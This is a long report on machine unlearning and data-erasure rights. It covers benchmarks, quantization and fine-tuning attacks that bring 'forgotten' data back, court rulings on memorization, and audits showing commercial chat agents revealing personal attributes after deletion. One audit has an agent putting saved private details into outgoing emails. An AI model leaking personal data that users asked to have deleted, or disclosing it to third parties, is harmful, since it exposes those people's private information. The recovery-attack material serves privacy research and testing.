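3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the data of many similar people. A user types in the person's address and age, and the model combines them with what it learned from the others to infer the person's state of health.
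4. An output is not the same thing as its use. A model can produce a risk score for a defendant, but a magistrate decides what to do with it. The clinic could delete every trace of the patient from its model and an agent could still send a harmless-looking letter to the wrong address.
5. Unlearning has side effects. To remove "Spiderman" thoroughly, a developer might delete everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, RMU aimed at knowledge useful for cyberattacks also cut the model's score on a general-knowledge exam from 65.1% to 52.8%.

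Because of the third point, even a perfectly retrained model might infer the patient's epilepsy from a prescription that a receptionist mentions.

### Whether suppression deserves the name

Yoon and colleagues argue that most of what papers on language models call unlearning is mislabeled. They would reserve the term for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a specified forget set. Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, trained refusals and filters would get other names, such as suppression or editing, because their developers usually measure whether the model withholds an answer, not whether it resembles a retrained one. Refusing can even count against a method, since a retrained model might give a partly correct answer to the same question.

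Many people who ask for deletion are mainly worried about exposure, and a model that reliably does not output their data may be all they need. Yoon and colleagues accept this objection when the aim is only to control outputs. They also accept that retraining a frontier model just to have a reference is often infeasible, but reply that a developer can then use a smaller or partial substitute, or make a weaker claim.

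This is partly a disagreement about wording, but the wording affects what patients believe. If the clinic tells the patient that it has deleted the record from the model, the patient will assume that nobody can get it back. If the clinic has only run gradient ascent, it can say only that the model no longer produces the record in response to ordinary prompts. What the law accepts as erasure is a separate question.

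Training a model to refuse questions from a dataset can leave intact the skills it learned from that data. Suppose a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions copied from another company's model without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics. The other company then demands that the developer delete the solutions. The developer could train the model to refuse the questions in that dataset, and the model would pass a test that asked only those questions. But it would still solve other hard problems with the ability it gained from the copied solutions.

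Yoon and colleagues call this a derived capability. Under the definition, an unlearned model should be only as good at mathematics as a model retrained without the solutions, so it can keep the skill if the retrained model would have it too. A developer who deletes the data but deliberately keeps an improvement that the retrained model would lack has not unlearned the data, even if keeping the improvement makes commercial sense.

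One patient's record contributes almost nothing to a model's skill, so removing it hardly affects the clinic. Removal would matter if a partner hospital had supplied a third of the referral letters in the training data and then withdrew them all. Much of the model's skill at writing referrals might come from those letters, and a properly unlearned version would then write worse referrals.

### What the benchmarks measure

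Three benchmarks appear in much of this research, and they measure different things.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10%. Since the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them elsewhere, and fine-tuning a comparison model without the data to be forgotten takes little compute. For each question, TOFU computes the probability the model assigns to the right answer relative to wrong ones. A statistical test then checks whether the unlearned model and the comparison model give similar distributions of these ratios. This comes close to the formal definition of unlearning, but Yoon and colleagues found that some later papers dropped the comparison model and counted wrong answers as success.

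MUSE uses real text from BBC News articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores a model in six ways, including whether the model can repeat the text, whether it can answer questions about the text, and whether an observer can tell that the text was in the training set. Only the last of these three involves a comparison with a retrained model. For the other two, less overlap with the true text counts as better, so a model that produces gibberish scores very well on both.

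WMDP contains multiple-choice questions on dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. An unlearning method succeeds if the model's accuracy falls towards 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. Because WMDP doesn't specify which training examples the model should lose, it tests whether developers can suppress a hazardous ability, and success is little evidence that a clinic has deleted a patient's record from a model.

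### Bringing the text back

If a method has removed the forget set's influence, ordinary changes to the model should not bring it back. Researchers have tested this by compressing the model and by training it further, both of which developers often do anyway.

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Wang and colleagues describe the usual rounding rule as

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = (largest weight) / (2^(N−1) − 1),

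where N is the number of bits. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.7, Δ is 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. Wang and colleagues explain the effect more generally. The model forgets only within a narrow region of possible weights, and rounding pushes it out.

On news articles from the unlearning benchmark MUSE, unlearned models reportedly kept an average of about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision, and about 54% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. For one version of the unlearning method NPO, rounding raised the score for repeating the articles word for word from 0.3 to 33.2 out of 100.

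In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested both kinds of change on Llama 3 8B, using 400 of TOFU's questions as the forget set. For the further training, they used 200 general-purpose instruction examples unrelated to the invented authors. Gradient ascent had reduced accuracy on the forget set to 0.028, and 50 steps of further training raised it to 0.436. Some methods that had failed to unlearn at all scored about 0.6 in the same experiments, so the model had recovered much of what it seemed to have lost.

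| Method | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | After simulated 4-bit rounding | After 50 unrelated training steps | Retain-set accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.262 | 0.436 | 0.521 |
| SCRUB | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.113 | 0.526 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.222 | 0.541 |
| DurableUn-SAF | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.045 |

SCRUB penalises drift from the original model, and SalUn concentrates changes on the weights that matter most to the forget set. Khan and Sohel's own method, DurableUn-SAF, applies unlearning to a rounded copy of the model during training.

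Their rounding result is less solid than the abstract suggests. They had fine-tuned a small add-on to the model and simulated the rounding there. When they merged the add-on into the model and used standard 4-bit software, the forgotten answers did not return, and accuracy after gradient ascent fell from 0.070 to 0.014. The standard 8-bit version brought some answers back, raising accuracy to 0.110. Wang and colleagues saw clear recovery at 4 bits with other models and data, so the risk seems real, but it depends on exactly how a developer compresses the model. An organisation would have to test the exact version it intends to run.

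### Whether recovery tests teach the answers

If a deletion test trains a model further and the model then answers correctly, it may have retained the supposedly deleted information, or it may have learned something from the test. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning from the test is a serious possibility.

Researchers trained Phi-1.5, a small model that Microsoft released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It then did better on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered, evidently because the questions share patterns that help a model guess. Someone who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might have wrongly concluded that it still remembered the authors.

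Optimised prompts can also contain answers. One attack on the WMDP benchmark puts a computer-optimised string of 100 tokens in front of every question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. The benchmark has just under 1,300 biology questions with four options each, or two bits per question, so the answers to 55% of them take about 1,430 bits and could in principle fit in the string. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then optimised a string on that copy using seven of the questions. Adding the string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, although nobody had removed any knowledge from that model.

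This weakens some of the evidence for recovery but does not remove it. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a case that is hard to explain as the model being taught the answers again. After RMU, a model answered 29.9% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Training it on five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, though they may have restored the model's general ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

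Khan and Sohel's jump to 0.436 falls somewhere in between. Their examples contained nothing about the authors, so the fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the model the answers. But gradient ascent may have damaged the model's general ability to answer in TOFU's style, and instruction training could have repaired it. Yoon and colleagues recommend a comparison that would settle this, which is to give a model that never saw the forget set the same 50 steps of training and measure how much its score rises. Khan and Sohel's fine-tuning results do not include such a model.

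### Methods built to resist recovery

Several groups published sturdier methods in 2026. Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason why forgotten knowledge returns so easily. They found that a model's internal representations vary mostly along a few directions that many texts share. Existing methods mainly change the model along those directions, and further training reverses more than 90% of the change in many of them. Their approximation for the share that an attacker recovers along one direction is

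recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is how much the representations vary along the direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If a direction has a hundredth of the variance, the attacker needs a hundred times as many steps. Their method, minor component unlearning, takes the dominant directions out of the calculation so that the forgetting happens along the others.

They tested it with a demanding attack that also addresses much of Feng and colleagues' objection. They split the forget set into two parts that reveal as little as possible about each other, made the model forget both, then retrained it on the larger part and tested it on the smaller. Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 57.6% on the computer-security questions. RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, and the attack brought it back to 54.6%. With their best combination of methods, the model scored 25.9% and the attack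 raised that only to 31.6%, while its general-knowledge score was almost unchanged at 64.7%.

Minor component unlearning accounts for only part of the improvement. Added to RMU alone, it reduced the score after the attack by less than one point. The large gains came from combining it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters the dominant directions out of each weight update. With CIR but without minor component unlearning, the score after the attack was 37.2%.

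Other attacks may still work. Xiao and colleagues did not test their models against quantization or jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Wang and colleagues built a method to withstand quantization, and it reduced knowledge of the forgotten news articles to about what it had been before rounding, or lower. It did much less to stop the model from repeating the text. For the version of NPO described above, the method lowered the word-for-word score after 4-bit rounding from 33.2 to 21.8, but the score had been 0.3 at full precision.

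DurableUn-SAF held up against both rounding and further training, but its accuracy on the data it was meant to keep was 0.045. It had forgotten nearly everything, which left little for an attacker to recover. Khan and Sohel call it an existence proof, not a system for use. With a gentler setting, accuracy was 0.317 on the data it was meant to keep and 0.275 on the data it was meant to forget. None of these methods has yet passed every test while leaving a useful model. All the experiments used models with nine billion weights or fewer, which are small compared with commercial systems.

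The clinic's best choice is therefore still to repeat the fine-tuning without the record. This does not rely on the patient's text staying hidden, and an auditor can check the list of files used in the new run.

Retraining the model does not change the clinic's search index, however. Xu and colleagues warn that search indexes, caches and agent memories can reintroduce removed information after a developer changes the weights. The clinic can delete the patient's passages from the index in the ordinary way, but it has to remember that they are there.

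## Erasure as a legal right: what can be demanded of a model

The clinic can remove the patient's record from its model by repeating the fine-tuning without it. Whether the patient can legally require the clinic to do this depends partly on whether a model's weights count as data about a person.

### What a deletion request requires of a database

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require an organisation to erase data about them if one of six grounds applies. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data, or the person may have withdrawn the consent that the use relied on. The organisation must report what it has done within a month, or within three if the request is complicated. It must also tell anyone it passed the data to about the erasure, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

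The patient may not be able to get the database row deleted. Many countries oblige clinics to keep medical records for years, and an exception to Article 17 covers data that an organisation must keep by law. But that duty doesn't require the clinic to train a letter-writing model on the record. If the clinic relied on the patient's consent for the training and the patient withdraws it, the clinic could have to keep the record in the database but remove it from the model, where deletion is much harder.

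California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents a right to have a business delete personal information it collected from them. The business has 45 days to comply, which it can extend once by another 45, and it must pass the request on to its contractors. State regulations let it comply by erasing the information, removing whatever identifies the person, or merging the information into group statistics. It may leave back-ups unchanged until it next restores or uses them. The act exempts medical information that other health-privacy laws already cover, so a patient probably could not use it to make a Californian clinic delete a diagnosis, but someone who mentioned the same diagnosis to a large online shop's chatbot could use it against the shop.

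### Whether weights are personal data

These rights apply to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Bogen and colleagues note that unlearning researchers often assume Article 17 covers trained models, although this is still debated.

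Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data, so merely keeping one is not processing under the GDPR, and nobody can demand erasure from the weights. A model holds fragments of words and numbers describing how those fragments go together, and the authority saw nothing there that points to one person as an IP address or a vehicle number can. People keep their rights over the training files and over the system's inputs and outputs. The authority also argued that unlawful training does not by itself make it unlawful to use the finished model.

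Hamburg's position fits most training text, which leaves only a diffuse influence on the model, but it does not fit text the model has memorized. A model that can reproduce a whole novel from its first few words holds more than general relations between fragments, and it can store a patient's letter in the same way. The argument from fragments would also exempt a compressed patient record, which is still personal data even though the compressed file contains no readable names.

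In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority, the EDPB said regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. The board expects developers to document their case with evidence such as how they selected the data and how well the model resisted attacks.

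Researchers can partly measure this risk by estimating the probability that the model outputs a given passage. But the board set no threshold, and a script may still extract a passage that a receptionist would be unlikely to come across. The clinic would have trouble showing that the risk is insignificant, because its model has more than enough capacity to memorize such a small dataset.

California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, addresses the question by listing formats in which personal information can exist. The list includes "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information" alongside paper documents, video tapes and encrypted files. The law does not specify how a business should delete anything from such a system, or how easily a system must output personal information to count as capable of it. The definition also covers more than memorized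 data, since a model can output a fact that it inferred or that a user just typed in. The deletion right is narrower and covers only what the business collected from the person.

The three positions would lead to different answers about the same file. In Hamburg's view, the clinic's patient has no claim against the weights. Under the EDPB's test, the patient has a claim unless the clinic can show that extraction is very unlikely. Under AB 1008, a model that can output the diagnosis is a form of personal information, but the medical exemption would probably block this patient's request.

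### What European institutions have changed or proposed since 2025

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name, may be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the person. By the same logic, a model that outputs only "the patient in room 12 has epilepsy" might be personal data for the clinic, which can look up the room, but not for an outside company. The distinction matters much less if the model outputs the patient's full name.

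The European Commission's digital omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would add a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators not to adopt that change.

Another part of the Commission's text would allow sensitive data, such as health information, to remain in AI training if the developer had tried to keep it out. A developer who found such data in a dataset or a model would have to remove it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop the system from using the data in its outputs or disclosing it. The clinic could not rely on this provision, because it trained on health records deliberately. The developer of its base model might be able to, if a web crawl had picked up the patient's posts on an epilepsy forum.

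Hutson and colleagues say that data protection authorities have also given no definitive guidance on how completely a model must forget. They think a regulator might accept a reasonable effort with the best available methods, but would probably find a breach if the model could still output someone's deleted home address.

### Two courts on whether weights are copies

A copyright claim can similarly depend on whether a model contains a copy of a work. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers a week apart.

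In the Munich case, GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a summary of the case, the court was convinced that two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, contained the lyrics in reproducible form. ChatGPT had recited them without being tricked into it. In the translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" and said it "can remain open how memorization works in detail". The EU's copyright exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI.

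The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It accepted that removing training data from a finished model is hard but left it to the provider to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, licences or retraining as ways to comply. A filter would affect only the outputs and leave the lyrics stored in the model. Moving the model to servers outside Germany might satisfy the order on storage without erasing anything.

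OpenAI appealed, and the case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to depend on whether memorization counts as reproduction.

On 31 July 2026 the same Munich chamber went further, ruling for GEMA against Suno, whose model generates music. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* explains that the court inferred memorization from the model's outputs, because short, open-ended prompts could reconstruct much of the songs. The text-and-data-mining exception again did not apply, since it covers copies needed for analysis, not the retention of whole works in a model's parameters. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing six works in the model and to stop offering that model in Germany. The order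 from Munich Regional Court I (2026) also covers altered versions of the songs, so Suno could not comply by blocking only exact matches.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on millions of its photographs. Late in the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because of gaps in its evidence and doubts about whether an English court had jurisdiction, according to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2026). Its main remaining copyright claim was secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, whatever the finished weights contained.

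Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a model can be an "article" under the copyright statute, even though it is not a physical object. But she rejected Getty's claim because the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point (IPKat, *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*), and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

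The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA had outputs that matched nine short texts, whereas Getty's argument did not depend on recovering any particular photograph from the weights. Both findings are what extraction research would predict, since a model can hold exact copies of a few well-known works and nothing recoverable from most others. An English court with evidence like GEMA's might have decided differently, although Smith's wording about the weights is general.

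Even if Getty wins, the ruling may have a limited effect. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the UK only when someone downloads the model. People who use the web version connect to servers abroad, so Stability could presumably keep offering that version. A clinic in the EU could not avoid the GDPR this way, because the regulation applies to organisations established there wherever they keep their servers.

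The Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. It is considering a claim by Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, over Google's Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026), the court's adviser in the case, described the two questions about training as hypothetical and recommended that the court not answer them. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, according to a press release, CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). But Szpunar advised that a chatbot can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances when it retrieves their articles to answer a question. The clinic's search index works in a similar way, and it plainly contains passages from the patient's record.

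The Munich reasoning resembles the EDPB's test, since both infer what a model contains from what people can get out of it. But copyright protects a particular expression, while data protection covers facts in any wording. If the clinic's model no longer reproduced the patient's exact sentences but still followed the patient's name with "epilepsy", it would pass a search for copied text but could still fail the EDPB's test.

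### Four remedies, from the mildest to the most severe

An output filter is the mildest remedy, and a clinic could install one in a day. Hutson and colleagues believe that filters and trained refusals reduce the risk of exposure but cannot meet a legal duty to erase, because the information stays in the weights. If Hamburg is right that only inputs and outputs contain personal data, a filter might be all the patient could demand of the running system.

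Approximate unlearning changes the weights, but further training or compression can bring the text back. It makes sense mainly where retraining is impractical. Hutson and colleagues suggest that it could suit cases where one person's data are a tiny part of a very large training set. The clinic has little reason to choose it, because retraining would take only a single fine-tuning run.

Retraining without the record satisfies even a strict reading of Article 17, and the clinic could probably finish within the one-month limit. A developer of a large model would have to collect requests and retrain periodically. Hutson and colleagues think regulators might tolerate a short delay, but the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", and a patient who had to wait eleven months for the next retraining would have good grounds to complain.

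The most severe remedy is to destroy the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required this in several settlements. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but it kept those photos. It also built face-recognition models using users' photos. The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete the unlawfully kept photos and the models, and to document the deletions.

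The following year Kurbo, a weight-management app for children, and its parent company WW International settled a case brought by the Department of Justice over data collected in breach of children's privacy law. They agreed to pay $1.5 million and to destroy any models built on the children's data.

Orders to destroy a model avoid the technical problem of removing individual records from it. They also take away what the company gained from the violation. Deleting only the photos would have left Everalbum with the face-recognition system it had built from them. Hutson and colleagues discuss an article in which the legal scholar Tiffany Li calls the trace that data leave in a model an "algorithmic shadow" and argues that regulators sometimes need to order the model destroyed to remove it.

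Neither case is a close precedent for the patient's request, because both companies had unlawfully handled many people's data and neither case involved a large general-purpose model. Bogen and colleagues think that requiring a developer to erase a whole model because one person asked would probably be an extreme reading of Article 17, since the model also reflects the data of thousands of other people. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 allows an order to erase an unlawfully trained model, but only if the order is proportionate and a milder measure would not work.

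Destroying the model and retraining it both require the clinic to discard the current weights, but only retraining lets it then build a new model from the other patients' records. If the clinic had a lawful basis for using those records, one patient's request is no reason to stop it from doing so. If it had trained on everyone's records unlawfully, retraining without this patient's records would leave the violation uncorrected for all the other patients, and a regulator could reasonably forbid the clinic to rebuild.

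### Matching the remedy to the violation

Hutson and colleagues propose that regulators choose among these remedies in proportion to the severity of the violation and the risk to people. A company that trained a model on biometric data without consent might have to retrain it without those data. If unlawful data made up much of the training set, or if the company could not separate them from the rest, it might have to delete the model.

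The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that a court deciding whether to order a model deleted should consider how blameworthy the company was, how much the unlawful data contributed to the model, and whether a milder remedy exists. He worries that deleting a very expensive model over a tiny fraction of its training data could punish a company far beyond the harm it did.

Under their proposal for settlements, a company would have to remove the data in question by a deadline or, if it could not, delete the model. A developer who had planned for deletion, for instance by training on separate shards of data, would risk less than one who had not. They would also extend deletion orders to models derived from the original, such as copies and smaller models trained on its outputs. Otherwise a company could delete the original and keep selling the derived models.

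The proposal is weaker on what counts as successful removal. Hutson and colleagues would let an order name approximate methods, such as targeted fine-tuning or adding noise to selected weights, if the company supported them with evidence such as test scores from before and after. But models have passed such tests and then produced the supposedly forgotten answers after a little more training. An order on these terms could reward a company for suppressing data without removing it. Hutson and colleagues warn that orders should not present filters or trained refusals as deletion, and the same caution should apply to approximate unlearning until someone shows that it lasts.

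It is also unclear what proportionality requires when a large developer has done nothing unlawful and one person asks for erasure. Retraining would cost far more than the request seems to justify, and destroying the model would be excessive. That leaves approximate unlearning or a filter, so in practice the person's right to erasure would get them only suppression. The Commission's omnibus proposal would allow that outcome for some sensitive data. Anyone who thinks Article 17 requires real removal would have to accept either very expensive retraining or limits on what developers may train on.

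### What a regulator could check

Since nobody can read a deletion off the finished weights, an inspector has to look at how the clinic carried it out. Hutson and colleagues suggest that investigators ask how a company handles deletion requests, how it has divided up its training data, what filters it has linked to particular requests, and whether it can reproduce its retraining runs. At the clinic, an inspector could make four checks:

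1. Search the files used in the new run for the patient's name and number, and for other records that repeat the same facts, such as a sister's family history.
2. Repeat the fine-tuning from the same base model, with the same files, settings and random seed. On matching hardware and software the result should be identical to the clinic's new model, or the clinic should be able to explain why it is not.
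3. Compare the new model's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, with that of the model the staff actually use. The inspector should also look for old versions on back-up disks, on suppliers' servers and in compressed copies.
4. Give the model the start of the patient's record and measure how likely it is to continue correctly, compared with a model that never had the record.

Repeating the training run is the strongest evidence of deletion, because a clinic could hand over a clean list of training files that isn't the one it used. This is practical for a fine-tuned model but hardly practical for a large model that took months to train. If a model was trained in shards, an inspector could repeat only the affected part. Testing the model's outputs can reveal a failed deletion but cannot confirm a successful one.

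A thorough inspection also creates a privacy risk. Hutson and colleagues describe research in which an attacker compared a model's predictions from before and after unlearning, and worked out whose data the developer had removed. This sometimes revealed more than an attack on the original model alone. An inspector who needs both versions should therefore keep them secure, and the clinic should destroy the old one as soon as the inspection ends.

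## Agent memory: deleting what an agent has kept and passed on

Suppose the clinic has fine-tuned its model again without the patient's record and destroyed the old version. The receptionist's agent still has its note that the patient has epilepsy and prefers calls in the morning. The note is plain text with a name in it, so an administrator could find and delete it in a minute. Deleting it would be enough if the agent had kept the diagnosis nowhere else and had never used it.

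### Where an agent keeps information

AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, distinguishes an agent's logs from its working memory, which the agent draws on to do its tasks. The part of working memory that carries over into later sessions can hold three kinds of content:

- Facts, such as the patient's diagnosis.
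- Past events, such as two failed attempts to ring the patient in March. An agent can reuse these as examples when a similar task comes up.
- Working rules, such as "ring patients with epilepsy before noon". Some agents revise their own rules from experience.

The software may keep the same content as a full chat history, short facts that a model extracted from that history, and summaries of whole sessions. It may also keep a search index of these items and a cache of recent search results or answers for reuse. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds audit records and stores that several agents share.

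All of these look much easier to erase than weights. An administrator can read the note, search for others with the same name, and delete them without changing what the agent has stored about anyone else. The first three of the five assumptions therefore roughly hold for a single entry.

Many agents' "forgetting" functions do not delete anything. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the most common approach gradually lowers the priority of old memories, so searches return them less often. The right question can still retrieve them. Other systems delete the entry the user selects but keep the summaries and embeddings made from it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) found that the delete function in one version of mem0, an open-source memory program, copies the deleted text into a history table.

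### How one fact spreads

Ameur and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells an agent her new door code. That evening the agent saves the code as a fact and writes a summary of the day. A week later it uses the summary to update Alice's profile. If she then has her message deleted, the code remains in the saved fact, the summary and the profile, and perhaps in the previous night's backup. In one of their tests, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages. The smallest model they tried copied 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly into memories it wrote.

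Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, 2026) measured how much such copies matter. They hid random codes in chat histories, had a model summarise each session, and then deleted only the original text. An attacker questioning the agent could still get the code from a summary in about 20% of cases, roughly as often as with no deletion. Rewriting, removing or redacting the summaries reduced this to zero. Xu and colleagues, describing what seems to be an earlier version of the experiment, report that about 10% remained after rewriting. The deletion test used only 50 chat histories. It may also understate the risk for the clinic, because a summary is more likely to leave out a meaningless code than a diagnosis.

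*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, using two matching agents for each invented secret. One received the secret and then had the original record deleted, while the other never received it. A single question recovered about two thirds of the secrets from the first group and none from the second, so the answers did not come from guessing. The two-thirds figure is a poor guide to real products because the summaries in this experiment were just the original records joined together. But another test stored a code only as separate parts, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62–99% of cases, although the whole code no longer appeared anywhere in memory.

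Xu and colleagues describe what a complete deletion would have to cover as

Cl(r) = Seed(r) ∪ Desc(r) ∪ Restore(r).

For a request r, Seed(r) is everything that contains the information, Desc(r) is everything derived from it, and Restore(r) is anything that could bring it back. At the clinic, these would include the agent's note, any profile or cached answer based on it, and the back-ups. The formula defines what to delete but does not help anyone find it. If the clinic deletes the note but misses the cached answer, Xu and colleagues call the result split forgetting.

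Deleting some traces would do little for the patient's privacy. The rule about ringing patients with epilepsy before noon may have come from this one patient's preference, and it would keep affecting the agent's behaviour after the note is gone, but it no longer identifies the patient.

### Secrets that no record states

A reader can sometimes work out a deleted fact from records that never mention it. Suppose the clinic deletes every mention of epilepsy but keeps a message about a neurology appointment, another about collecting tablets, and a third in which the patient asks for a lift because of a temporary driving ban. Together, these messages strongly suggest the diagnosis.

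Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, built a test of this problem with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. Each secret has one or more messages that disclose it, D, and several combinations of other messages from which a reader could infer it. A deletion X succeeds if

D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every such combination S.

It must remove every disclosure and at least one message from each combination. Each secret had about 16 combinations on average, but removing the right three messages was usually enough to break them all.

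The researchers first deleted the disclosures and everything derived from them. In a system that stored each message separately, the share of secrets the agent could identify through its own search fell from over 90% to under 60%. When they gave the model all the surviving evidence directly, it identified 85–99% of the secrets across the five memory designs tested. They then let a model choose ten more messages to delete for each secret, and 39–76% of the secrets were still recoverable. The main difficulty was that the search often missed the messages that mattered.

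These figures measure what the surviving records could reveal to someone who already knew which ones to read, and an ordinary user would learn less. It is unclear whether a patient could or should demand deletion this thorough, since the clinic needs to know about the neurology appointment. A system can at least avoid promising that nobody will be able to work out the diagnosis.

### What five commercial agents revealed after deletion

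Researchers could inspect the memory in those experiments, but in commercial products they can usually see only a settings page and the agent's answers. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *ForgetMeNot*, audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika under these conditions in June and July 2026. They ran about 3,800 sessions using two invented people, each with 83 personal attributes such as a home address, an illness or a bankruptcy.

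They gave the agents this information in two ways. In ordinary chats, the invented user mentioned personal details while asking for help with a task, without asking the agent to remember them. In other chats, the user pasted in a document or email that contained phrases such as "remember this". The researchers then questioned the agents with all memory switched on, again after deleting the chat history, and finally after deleting both the chats and the saved memories. They waited 48 hours after each deletion because providers say deletion can take time.

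Some questions were direct, asking whether the agent remembered a particular attribute. Others were adversarial, such as a task that required the attribute or an urgent request to finish a sentence containing it. The table gives the share of answers that revealed the correct attribute after the final deletion:

| Agent | Ordinary chats, direct questions | Ordinary chats, adversarial prompts | Pasted text, direct questions | Pasted text, adversarial prompts | Mean |
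|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

Jarin and colleagues conclude that complete deletion substantially reduces leakage without eliminating it, but their figures for two of the agents are less favourable. After ordinary chats, ChatGPT revealed the attribute in 35.0% of answers to direct questions when only the chat history had been deleted, and in 26.7% when the saved memories had been deleted too. For Copilot, deleting the saved memories as well lowered the rate only from 24.8% to 23.8% after ordinary chats, but from 33.3% to 1.9% after pasted text. The researchers do not explain this difference, and nobody outside Microsoft can inspect the storage to find the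 cause.

To rule out guessing, they gave the invented people rare but plausible attributes and used GPT-2, an older language model, to check that the values were hard to predict. This works well for a passport number or an unusual illness, but less well for gender, relationship status or how often someone drinks, where a guess has a fair chance of being right. They did not report asking the same questions from accounts that had never received the information, as Saleh and colleagues did, so the guessing rate is unknown.

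Guessing is unlikely to explain every result, since ChatGPT still revealed one invented user's ulcerative colitis and the approval of an H-1B work visa after deletion. Claude's 0.3% and 0.6%, the smallest figures, are less certain. The model that judged whether each answer revealed an attribute agreed with human reviewers 99% of the time, so these figures are within the range of its errors. Gemini's results also need caution, because its option to delete all memories was unavailable during the test and the researchers could delete only its chats and activity.

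The audit also compared what users could see with what the agents had kept. When the chat history was deleted but saved memories were left in place, asking about specific attributes revealed on average 21.2 percentage points more of them than the memory page displayed. The gap was 25.5 points after users had pasted in text. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the attributes after ordinary chats. A user who deletes every entry on the memory page therefore cannot be sure that the list was complete.

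In a separate test, the researchers prompted Gemini to write and send emails. They counted an attribute as disclosed if it appeared in the email that arrived but nowhere in the current conversation. The disclosure rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes were disclosed at least once, including a home address and details of a miscarriage. Memory was switched on throughout, so the disclosures were not a failure of deletion. But a saved fact can reach a stranger's inbox this way, and the memory settings have no effect there.

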